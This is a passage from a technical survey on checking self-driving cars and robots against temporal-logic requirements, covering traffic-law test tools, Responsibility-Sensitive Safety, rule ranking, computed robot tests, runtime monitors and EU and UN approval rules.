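Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, U-turns and emergency lanes. However, the vehicles passed the emergency-lane rule vacuously, because the recordings contained no congestion in which drivers would have had to form an emergency lane.

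Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the work to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds within 1 m of the stop line. About 90% of vehicles at two real junctions satisfied the rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the share among those that did must have been much lower. Vehicles that broke the rule usually rolled slowly across the line or stopped on it or just beyond it.

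If most people fail a test within seconds, an automated car's failure can't show that it drives worse than people do. A tester could learn more by applying the same formulas to human and automated cars in similar traffic, and comparing how often, how long and by how much each breaks them. When Edviken and Lundström tested Zenseact's trajectory planner, they measured the size of violations using robustness, defined as the gap minus the safe distance.

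### LawBreaker

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested a complete driving system against traffic law. They had noticed that existing tools often checked only whether a car reached its destination without a collision, so a car could run every red light and still pass.

They first went through 60 Chinese traffic laws. Their STL-based language could express 57 of them. One of the exceptions tells drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff. But they could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. None of the 12 motorway laws was testable.

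LawBreaker then lists the ways to break each law. For instance, a car can break the rule "whenever the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing, stop" by ignoring the light or by ignoring the pedestrian. A genetic algorithm searches for all these violations at once by changing the weather, the time of day and the movements of other road users. It uses robustness to measure how close each run came to each violation. When it finds one kind of violation, it removes it from the list and continues with the rest.

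Sun and colleagues ran the tool on versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. In one test, Apollo had room to stop at a yellow light but rushed through and caused a crash. In another, it had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, then hesitated so long that it crossed on red.

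Apollo received the true positions of all obstacles from the simulator, as its developer recommended, because its perception software was still under development. The violations therefore can't be due to missed pedestrians or misjudged distances. They suggest a problem in Apollo's decision-making or in the formulas.

Some of the formulas are stricter than the law. Article 38 allows a car to turn right on red if it doesn't hinder anyone. LawBreaker's formula requires the car to start moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way. A car that waits for green therefore breaks the formula but not the law.

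The formula for yellow lights has a different problem. It requires a car to stop within three time steps if the light is yellow and the stop line is within 3.5 units of distance, presumably metres. A car travelling at 36 km/h needs 5 m to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s², so it can't stop before the line if it is that close when the light changes. The German junction rule avoids this by forbidding a car to cross on yellow only if it could have stopped without braking harder than 4 m/s².

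These details also matter for later projects that reuse the formulas. *FixDrive* (2025), which repairs faulty driving behaviour, uses LawBreaker's specifications of Chinese and Singaporean law.

### Later tests of driving systems

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent test of this kind in *ROMAN*. They tested Apollo in the CARLA simulator against 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law written in STL, and generated at least one violation of every clause. At junctions of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed eight clauses and a newer tool, ABLE, missed three. ROMAN averaged 6.41 violations there, 56% more than LawBreaker but only 8% more than ABLE.

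ROMAN uses a neural network to compose traffic scenarios and gives more dangerous violations a greater weight. A language model scores each violation from 0 to 4 for both severity and frequency, and the weight is the product of the two scores, divided by 4. A police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights.

ROMAN composes scenarios to produce violations, so the violation of all 81 clauses doesn't show how often Apollo breaks the law. Chi and colleagues also use the formula for turning right on red as their worked example, so at least one of the 81 violations may consist of a car waiting when it was allowed to go.

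Apollo has separate modules for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end driver learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions largely as a single system, so a tester has even fewer internal steps to examine. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports how often four such research systems broke traffic rules in simulation, using counts per kilometre rather than robustness values.

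On one of four benchmarks, the driving system LMDrive committed 2.89 traffic-light violations per kilometre. Most happened when the light had already been red for a while, so they weren't borderline cases. Transfuser never exceeded 0.21 traffic-light violations per kilometre on any benchmark, but on one it had the most stop-sign violations of the four drivers, at 1.54 per kilometre. A single pass-or-fail test of "obeys traffic law" would have failed both systems without showing that their faults differ.

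*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a national competition in China that tested real vehicles. Twenty automated cars from research institutions drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them. The organisers designed 15 scenarios to provoke violations, and a monitor in the boot of each car checked the recorded paths against conditions derived from traffic law. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians on a crossing. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving either. But unlike the results from LawBreaker and ROMAN, this result doesn't depend on a simulator's model of the car.

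### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Obeying traffic law doesn't guarantee that a car will never crash. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to provide that guarantee. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the aim is to prove mathematically that cars that follow the rules won't collide.

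The best-known rule sets a minimum gap to the car ahead:

d_RSS = v·t + a·t²/2 + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2c), or zero if this is negative.

The symbols mean the same as in the German rule, except that b is now the braking the follower is sure to apply. RSS also allows for the follower, which may still be accelerating at a rate a when the car ahead begins to brake. If a is zero, the two formulas are the same.

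In STL, the simplest version of the rule is *always (gap − d_RSS ≥ 0)*. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) credits Arechiga with an early formalisation of the RSS distance in STL. A fuller version allows the gap to become too small, as when another vehicle cuts in, but then requires the follower to start braking at b or more within t seconds and continue until the gap is large enough again. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses STL rules of this type to guide the search for dangerous test cases.

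The result depends heavily on the constants. Edviken and Lundström collected three sets of values from the literature. The table applies them to the same two cars, at 35 and 25 m/s, with the German rule in the first row.

| Values | Response time t | Acceleration a | Follower's braking b | Leader's braking c | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German motorway rule | 0.3 s | 0 | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 42 m |
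| RSS, first set | 0.5 s | 4.1 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 128 m |
| RSS, second set | 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 149 m |
| RSS, third set | 0.5 s | 5.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 165 m |

A car that follows at 100 m easily passes under the German values but fails under all three sets of RSS constants. A report that a car "satisfies RSS" therefore means little unless it includes the constants used.

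The theorem also assumes that other road users behave within limits. The car ahead must never slow down faster than c, but it would if it hit a stationary lorry. With the first set of RSS values, the follower may need 167 m to stop but would have only 128 m. It could still avoid a crash by braking at about 6.2 m/s² instead of 4.6, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. No choice of constants would remove such assumptions completely. Edviken and Lundström give the example of a car surrounded by others, which cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it.

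RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause a collision, but can't ensure that it is never in one. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but a tester has to record whether the other road users kept to the assumptions, because a collision doesn't refute the theorem if they didn't. Following RSS is also not the same as obeying the law. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't come from any national law.

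A formula can also describe the situation a test is supposed to contain. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses the RSS distance to define danger in a set of critical scenarios from an international standard. A tester can use such a formula to detect a vacuous pass by checking whether a recorded run included the intended situation, such as a dangerous cut-in. Corso and Kochenderfer search for an STL formula that describes the behaviour of other road users that makes an automated car crash. For a simple rule-based driver, behaviour generated from the best formulas caused at least ten times as many crashes as the baseline, a form of importance sampling.

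### Ranking the rules

So far, each formula has stood alone or as one part of a long conjunction (rule 1 and rule 2 and so on). This is a problem when a car can't obey all the rules at once. Suppose a person steps into the lane, and the car has to keep 1 m away from people and stay on its side of a solid line. It has two options:

- It can swerve, pass the person at 1.5 m and cross the line by 0.8 m.
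- It can stay in its lane, 0.2 m from the line, and pass the person at 0.4 m.

Both options violate the conjunction, so a true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish them. Ranking them by robustness favors the wrong one. Swerving has margins of 0.5 m for the person and −0.8 m for the line, so its robustness is −0.8. Staying in the lane has margins of −0.6 m for the person and 0.2 m for the line, so its robustness is −0.6, and it counts as the smaller failure.

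In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules by priority instead. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. If the rule about people comes first, swerving is better, because it doesn't violate that rule at all, while staying in the lane violates it by 0.6 m. The rule about the line would matter only if both outcomes violated the first rule equally.

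One could try to repair the conjunction by adding an exception, such as "do not cross the line unless this is necessary to avoid a person", but a single run can't show whether crossing was necessary, just as it can't show whether a robot took the shortest safe route. Another option is to add up weighted violations, an approach similar to ROMAN's use of weights. But enough minor offences can then outweigh a serious one, which a strict ranking prevents.

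A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. It might place the safety of people above both the solid-line rule and passenger comfort, but leave those two unranked. Some outcomes then can't be compared until someone decides which of the two takes priority. Censi and colleagues also identify which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities, so that several people can extend it without undoing one another's decisions.

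Strict ranking has its own weakness, because even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If the car would pass a person at 0.99 m, violating the first rule by 1 cm, the ranking requires it to avoid that violation even by driving across the solid line into an empty oncoming lane. The thresholds of the highest rules therefore need particular care.

Rulebooks are also easier to use for planning than for testing. A planner can compare candidate paths and choose the best. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for rules written in STL. A tester who sees only the path the car took needs a model of the car and its surroundings to work out which other paths were possible.

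### What companies document

Censi and colleagues wrote that they used rulebooks to define the behaviour they wanted from the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy, which later became part of Motional. Their statement doesn't show whether a violation in testing could hold back new software.

Edviken and Lundström describe testing with company software in more detail. Zenseact supervised their master's thesis and supplied the trajectory planner. One requirement allowed hard braking only when traffic justified it, which they defined as the car having been too close to another vehicle throughout the last half-second. This period should have varied with the situation, but their software accepted only fixed time bounds. Their search found at least one counterexample, in a simulated cut-in. The thesis shows that a student project could connect a company's planner to a falsifier, but it is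 not evidence that Zenseact adopted the method for routine use.

Other companies have sponsored research, co-written papers or supplied test problems. BMW helped fund the work on German traffic rules, and a Mitsubishi Electric employee co-wrote the formalisation of the ISO scenarios. In 2014, Toyota engineers published a fuel controller as a challenge for verification researchers, and the falsification competition still uses it.

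All of this is published research or a description of development practice. None of it documents a company releasing or withholding a vehicle because of a temporal-logic result. Companies may use such results internally without saying so, since they have commercial reasons to keep their release criteria private. Waymo, for example, supports its safety claims mainly by publishing comparisons of crash rates, which don't show what tests a new version of its software has to pass.

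## How have formal requirements been used to test and monitor robots?

Recordings of ordinary traffic include many red lights and pedestrians, but a delivery robot may work for weeks before somebody shuts a door in front of it. To see how the robot responds, a tester has to create the situation while keeping the test possible to pass. A research group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has developed a way to compute such tests from temporal-logic formulas.

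### Making the robot meet the situation

The method uses two formulas. The first is the robot's requirement, such as *eventually at the goal*. The second is the test objective, which describes what the tester wants to see along the way. The robot has no access to this objective. The tester can block some of the robot's moves but can't force it to make any.

In *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems*, Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024) look for a way to block some of the robot's moves so that every run that meets the robot's requirement also meets the test objective, while a robot that decides correctly can still succeed. This prevents vacuous passes, because the robot can't reach its goal without encountering the situation of interest.

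The tester needs to know where the robot can be and what moves it can make from each place, but not how it chooses among those moves. Graebener and colleagues call this "gray-box" testing.

### A corridor with five cells

The following corridor is a small version of an example that Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, use to explain the method:

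left exit – A – start – B – right exit

The robot starts in the middle and moves one cell at a time. It is required to reach either exit, but the tester wants it to visit both A and B first, perhaps because their floors are slippery in different ways.

An earlier version of the method, in *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021), used permanent obstacles, which can't achieve this. If the tester walls off the left exit, the robot can go right and leave without visiting A. Walling off the right exit lets it skip B, and walling off both makes the test impossible. The obstacles therefore have to depend on what the robot has done so far.

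The construction therefore adds memory to the map. Each node of the new graph pairs a cell with the set of key cells the robot has visited, so "at A, having visited only A" and "at A, having visited both" are different nodes. In general, automata built from the two formulas provide this memory. For this corridor, the graph has 12 reachable nodes and 16 moves between them.

Two of the 16 moves let the robot leave too early: from A to the left exit when it has visited only A, and from B to the right exit when it has visited only B. If the tester blocks both moves, every remaining path to an exit goes through A and B. In the real corridor, the tester closes the left exit if the robot reaches A first. The robot then has to turn round, and the right exit is open when it reaches B. If the robot goes to B first, the tester closes the right exit instead and leaves the left one open.

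A computer finds these cuts by treating the graph as a network of pipes. For each move e, let d_e be 1 if the tester cuts the move and 0 otherwise, and let f_e be the flow along it. A move can carry at most one unit of flow and a cut move can carry none, so d_e + f_e ≤ 1. Whatever flows into a node must flow out again, except at the start and the exits. The program then maximises

(flow leaving the start) − (number of cuts) / (number of moves).

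A further constraint removes the paths that bypass the test objective. Set aside the nodes where the robot has met the test objective but not yet reached an exit. Every other node gets a label μ between 0 and 1, with 1 at the start and 0 at the exits. For each move from u to v that doesn't touch one of the nodes set aside,

d_(u,v) ≥ μ_u − μ_v.

The program therefore has to cut any such move where the label decreases. On a path that skips the test objective, the label starts at 1 and ends at 0, so it must decrease on at least one move, and the tester blocks the path there.

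In the corridor, one unit of flow can visit A first and another B first, so the two cuts score 2 − 2/16 = 1.875. The tester could also force the robot to go left at the start and then close the left exit. This also takes two cuts but leaves only one route, so it scores 0.875. Maximising the flow therefore leads to a test in which the robot still has decisions to make.

The tester also has to consider how the corridor looks to the robot. Keeping both exits shut until the robot has visited A and B would allow the same paths through the graph, but a robot that doesn't know the test objective would see two closed exits and could reasonably give up. To ensure that the robot can pass the test, *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, requires that the obstacles always leave a visible route to the goal. It also forbids the tester from closing a door once the robot has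 committed to going through, and from making a collision inevitable.

The optimisation problem is NP-hard, so solving it can take much longer as the map grows. Graebener and colleagues report that they can reliably solve medium-sized problems with thousands of integer variables. They released the method as an open-source Python package, Floras.

In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018), the tester describes a suspected fault, and the method computes a strategy that reacts to the system and reveals the fault if it is present. On a component of a real satellite, such strategies detected bugs that random testing rarely finds. Graebener and colleagues argue that describing faults in advance works well for a component but becomes intractable for a whole robot, whose failures can involve many outputs at once.

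### Trials on legged robots

Badithela and colleagues tried their method on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. In one trial, the robot had to fetch a beaver from a hallway and bring it back to the laboratory. The test objective was for the robot to use two different doors. The robot left through door 2. Once it had reached the beaver, the tester shut that door, and the robot returned through door 1.

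In another trial, the robot had to reach the beaver, and the test objective was for it to jump, lie down and stand along the way. Lights at different heights marked the places for these movements. After each movement, the method unlocked a door or kept it locked, depending on which movements the robot had already made. A light turned green if the door was unlocked and red if it was still locked.

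Graebener and colleagues later tested two quadruped robots, using both obstacles and moving test agents. Their test objectives included running low on fuel and walking over difficult terrain.

These trials show that the computed tests work on physical robots. They provide less evidence about unknown controllers, because the software that chose the A1's route was generated from temporal logic with a planning toolbox called TuLiP. A learned controller might respond to a closed door by walking into it. The test would then have exposed a fault, but the method's guarantee that the robot meets the test objective covers only runs in which the robot succeeds.

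A related method did expose a weakness. In *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023), a quadruped crossed a grid while other robots moved to the positions that, in theory, made its task hardest. The quadruped repeatedly tried to cut corners between cells just as another robot was moving to the corner. It corrected itself each time, but tests with only stationary obstacles might never have revealed the problem.

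Computed tests work best alongside the search methods described earlier. Synthesis determines which door to close and when, and a falsifier can then vary the exact timing or the friction of the floor. But because the tester chooses the situations, a series of passes can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### ROVER

Sakano and colleagues score recorded runs without changing the robot's surroundings. In ROVER, an evaluator without access to the controller writes STL rules, calculates the robustness of each run, and tells the developer which rules the policy needs to follow better. The developer retrains the policy, and the evaluator scores it again.

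They tried this in the racing game Mario Kart, with 100 runs on a single track, and in a simulator where a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had to reach randomly placed goals among stationary obstacles. The table gives the results before and after retraining.

| Setting | Rule | Runs that passed | Lowest robustness | Mean robustness of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Keep the speed below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
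| Game | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Game | In a sharp turn, wait for the car to straighten before accelerating | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |
| Robot | After a sharp turn, return to gentle steering within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Robot | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
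| Robot | After coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8% (meaning percentage points), but the gains in their table average 39.5 points. The average comes to 43.8 if the robot's gain on the sharp-turn rule is 53 points, as a caption in the paper states, but the increase from 9% to 36% is 27 points. The 53 is the gain on the speed rule and was probably copied by mistake.

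Violations became less severe on only three of the six rules, and on one of those the change was tiny. This is partly because of how the rules measure severity. The figures for leaving the track are consistent with a score of 1 for every pass and −19 for every failure, so the lowest value stays at −19 if even one run fails. On the acceleration rule, the number of failing runs fell from 13 to 5, but the failures were worse on average, probably because retraining had removed the milder ones.

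The improvement may not be due entirely to the evaluator's feedback. The original TurtleBot policy was deliberately under-trained, and the retrained one had a few hundred extra training episodes as well as a revised reward. There was no third policy with the extra episodes and the old reward, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

The three TurtleBot rules also leave out some important behaviour, since none of them forbids a collision as such. The retrained robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 simulated runs, and the other 13 ended in a collision or ran out of time.

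The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation for the physical TurtleBot, the same as the gain in simulation. The account of the physical trial describes a smoother path after retraining but doesn't give the number of runs. The trial area was a quarter the size of the simulated one, and the robot moved at half the speed and turned more often than in simulation. The trial supports the claim that the retrained policy works on the physical robot, but not the 27% figure.

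ROVER doesn't address which runs to record, so a 99% pass rate on one unchanging track is not evidence of the pass rate on another. If the probability distribution of the disturbances is known, the rare-event method of Scher and colleagues could help choose the runs.

### How laboratories evaluate learned policies

Most evaluations of learned robot policies are simpler than ROVER. A person or a program decides at the end of each trial whether the robot completed its task, and the researchers report the success rate.

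According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, and researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, at the two-sided 95% confidence level. It also warns that trials with the same equipment or operator may not be independent.

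Some groups run many more trials. *CLIFT* (2026), which describes how to adapt a Google robot model to particular tasks on a humanoid, uses 100 hardware trials per task in each round of training. Each trial starts from one of a fixed set of layouts, with six for packing a box, ten for inserting a cup and five for handing over a plate. A task-specific criterion determines whether the trial is a success or a failure.

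Reusing the same layouts makes comparisons between policies fairer, because no policy gets easier starts than another. But 100 trials from five layouts provide little evidence about a sixth layout. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, which should be judged by the number of objects tested rather than the number of trials.

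People can misjudge even a simple criterion such as success. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), people judged whether each trial succeeded and answered more detailed questions about it. Others who checked their answers disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases and about the detailed questions in 6.25%. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 60% and 80%, but they would make it very hard to show a failure rate below 1%.

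Automatic scoring can also count successes that the policy didn't earn. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of 200 simulated scenes were scored as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The formula *eventually(0..15) done* would also have counted those scenes as successes.

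The criteria in these works are success or failure, detailed questions, and progress scores rather than temporal-logic formulas. One likely reason is that evaluating a formula requires signals. A person can see whether a cup is upright, but a program needs a reliable measurement of the cup's angle at every moment.

Formulas could still help show where a failure began. *CLIFT* describes a rival policy that continued its sequence of movements even when the manipulation had failed. A verdict at the end of the trial records only that the policy failed, while a rule such as *(not lifting) until gripped* would identify the step that went wrong.

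Because robustness is a continuous score, it could also reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a difference took 80 trials when each was scored as a success or failure, but 18 with a continuous score. However, a policy with higher average robustness can still fail more often.

When work on real robots uses temporal logic, it is often to plan their movements. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) gives a Unitree Go1 quadruped a reach-avoid formula much like the delivery robot's. The Go1 must stay inside a 4 × 4 workspace, avoid obstacles, and come within 0.4 of its goal between 25 and 30 seconds after the start. The planner uses the formula to choose a route, and it had to replan during the demonstration because the real robot moved differently from the simulated one.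 The recorded path satisfied the formula, but one successful demonstration is very little evidence that the next run would satisfy it too.

### Monitoring the robot at work

Engineers who test a robot before deployment have to guess what it will encounter. A runtime monitor evaluates the requirement while the robot works, so it collects evidence under the conditions of actual use. If the delivery robot completes 299 journeys in the hospital without a violation, the 1% bound on its failure rate applies to journeys like those, and engineers don't have to assume that their tests resembled real use.

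A monitor has to evaluate runs before they finish. Besides the verdicts true, false and not yet known, an STL monitor can report the range that must contain the final robustness. On the delivery robot's clean run, that range is −7.8 to 0.2 m at the start, since the robot is 8 m from its goal and no distance can be negative. The range is −4.3 to 0.1 m after 10 seconds and −1.0 to 0.1 m after 20 seconds. At 30 seconds both ends are 0.1 m. If the upper end falls below zero, the run has violated the requirement whatever happens next.

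The range can only shrink, which makes it hard to count violations. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds the limit at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the upper end of the range drops to −5. The vehicle slows down and then exceeds the limit again from time 40 to 45, but the monitor's output doesn't change.

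Zhang and colleagues instead check at each moment whether the current values contribute to a violation. Their monitor registers both episodes and shows when the vehicle is getting back under the limit, without needing much more computing time.

### Predicting a violation

A predictive monitor can raise an alarm before the robot hits the trolley. It forecasts the rest of the run and computes the robustness of the forecast. Conformal prediction, used earlier to bound the next run's robustness, can supply a safety margin for errors in the forecast.

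Suppose the hospital has records of 99 journeys. For each, it calculates how much the forecast after 10 seconds overestimated the final robustness. It sorts these errors from lowest to highest, and the 95th is 0.12 m. If the next journey comes from the same distribution, there is at most a 5% chance that its forecast will be too high by more than 0.12 m. The monitor therefore raises an alarm whenever the forecast is below 0.12 m.

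Violations without an alarm can then occur on at most 5% of journeys. If the robot violates its requirement on only 1% of journeys, a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets this limit. To limit missed violations to 0.1% of journeys in this way, the hospital would need at least 999 recorded journeys.

The margin doesn't limit false alarms. Even with a perfect forecast of 0.1 m for the clean run, the monitor would raise an alarm on a journey that passes. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 journeys would end in a violation, and the monitor misses 5% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. It would give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

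In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of probabilistic margin to monitor a simulated head-on encounter between two ships. From 1,500 simulated paths of the other ship, they computed, for each future moment, a region that should contain the ship. After checking these regions against another 1,500 paths, they concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that at least 95.9% of paths stay inside the regions throughout.

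The monitor calculates the lowest and highest robustness that any position in these regions allows. If both are positive, it declares the requirement satisfied, and if both are negative, violated. Otherwise it gives no verdict. A violation can therefore follow a verdict of "satisfied" in at most 4.1% of encounters. This limit applies to a single forecast, so a monitor that makes a new one every few seconds has more chances to be wrong. As in the hospital example, the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, whose number also depends on whether the crew treats "no verdict" as an alarm.

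A test on a simulated quadrotor shows how caution can cause unnecessary alarms. Using regions of this kind, Krasowski and colleagues found a robustness between 0.035 and 0.131. Computing the range directly from simulated flights gave 0.063 to 0.120. If every limit in the requirement had been stricter by 0.05, the direct method would still have shown that the requirement was satisfied, but the result from the regions would have been inconclusive. Using the regions was faster, taking 0.4 seconds instead of 6.6, and they remain valid if the requirement changes.

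Both kinds of margin are reliable only if future behavior resembles the data used to set them. Krasowski and colleagues took the paths for calibration and for the encounter from the same simulation, but a real captain may steer differently.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if somebody or something can act on it. One option is for a simpler controller to take over. For the delivery robot, this could be a few lines of code that apply the brakes. The learned policy drives as long as the monitor raises no alarm, and engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller together keep the robot safe.

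The switch has to happen early enough to allow for the time between the monitor's checks. In the barrier-certificate example, a robot travelling at 1 m/s had to start braking 1 m from an obstacle to stay half a metre away from it. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 m between checks, so the switching threshold has to be 1.1 m.

This kind of threshold can make the robot much less useful. If the monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in any direction, a robot 0.6 m wide that travels at 1 m/s will brake in every doorway less than 2.8 m wide. Measuring only in the direction of travel avoids this, but the monitor could miss a porter approaching from the side.

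Frequent braking can also make the robot miss its deadline, and some machines don't have a safe way to stop. A quadruped in mid-jump has to land, and a quadrotor that cuts its motors falls.

A monitor can't detect an obstacle that its sensor misses, so it should have its own sensor, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, rather than share the policy's camera. A monitor also can't correct the formula it evaluates. If the formula doesn't forbid blocking the ward doorway, the monitor won't raise an alarm when the robot blocks it.

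If the simple controller takes over 40 times in 299 journeys and none ends in a violation, the 1% bound applies to the policy and the simple controller together. The policy alone might have failed on many of those 40 journeys, or the alarms might all have been false. The hospital can find out by replaying those 40 situations in a simulator with the simple controller switched off, if the simulator is accurate enough.

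## What evidence do regulators and safety standards accept?

A hospital can decide for itself what evidence it wants before it lets a delivery robot into its corridors, but a company that wants to sell driverless vehicles in Europe has to convince a type-approval authority, a public body that approves vehicle designs before they go on sale. The authority can't check every possible run, so it combines a limited number of tests with documents from the manufacturer and, later, reports on how the vehicles perform on the road.

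### What the European Union asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. It requires six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic scenarios | The manufacturer, starting from a minimum set in the regulation | Checks that they cover the intended conditions of use |
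| Safety concept and hazard analysis | The manufacturer | Makes spot checks of the argument and the design |
| Safety management system (the company's procedures) | The manufacturer | Audits it and issues a certificate for up to three years |
| Track and road tests | The authority or its technical service, or the manufacturer with the authority watching | Chooses the speeds, targets and other parameters |
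| Simulation | The manufacturer | Reviews whether the simulator is credible |
| In-service reports | The manufacturer | Receives them after approval |

The authority sees more than a pure black-box tester would. The manufacturer has to list every variable the system senses and explain how each affects the system's behaviour, though it can't explain this in much depth for a large neural network. Inspectors may also read the detailed hazard analysis, but only on the company's premises.

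Simulation alone is never enough for approval. The authority must conduct or watch a minimum set of physical tests, including at least five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian crossing the road, and an obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves. The regulation does not specify how many times each test must be repeated. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle would remain under safe control in untested conditions, so much of the case for approval depends on the manufacturer's own analysis.

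The overall standard is that the vehicle must not be riskier than a manually driven one in comparable service. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing that a vehicle meets that limit, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the formula in the section on passing runs.

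The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) notes that the scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of one vehicle type per year. If 1,500 vehicles drove day and night, they would need 2.3 years to complete those hours. The manufacturer can aim for the limit and argue that its design meets it, but no approval test can confirm this before the vehicles go on sale.

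### A rule that is almost a formula

The 2022 regulation contains no temporal logic, but some of its requirements are precise enough to translate. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) is above a threshold when the other vehicle enters its lane. The values in the regulation's table follow from

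threshold = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is how much faster the automated car is travelling, β its deceleration under full braking, ρ the time before it starts to brake, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The gap shrinks by v²/(2β) while braking removes the speed difference, and dividing this distance by v gives the first term. The last term is τ/2 because the brakes build up force gradually. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets β to 6 m/s², ρ to 0.1 seconds and τ to 0.3 seconds.

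For the two motorway cars in the safe-distance example, travelling at 35 and 25 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 m. The automated car must avoid a collision if the slower car cuts in 25 m ahead, but a collision after a cut-in at 10 m doesn't violate this rule. For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes gentler braking, so the threshold would be 22.4 m.

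The rule also requires that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. As a formula, it could read

*always (if (cut-in and time to collision > threshold and visible throughout the last 0.72 s) then always(0..10) (gap > 0)).*

The ten seconds are an addition, because the regulation doesn't say when the manoeuvre ends. The tester also shouldn't use the car's own detections to decide which vehicles are "visible", because a crash with a vehicle that the car overlooked would then pass vacuously.

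For automated valet parking, the 2026 regulation lifts the limit of 1,500 and adds separate requirements. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. It must also keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that it can detect and react to.

The manufacturer specifies both the "smallest relevant object" and the distance. A manufacturer whose car can't detect a crawling toddler could therefore declare a larger object and get an easier test. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and has to notice if the declared object is too large for a car park that families use.

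### The UN rules and the United States

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted international rules for driverless vehicles, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes its requirements as a safety management system; tests in simulation, on a track and in real traffic; a safety case; and monitoring after deployment.

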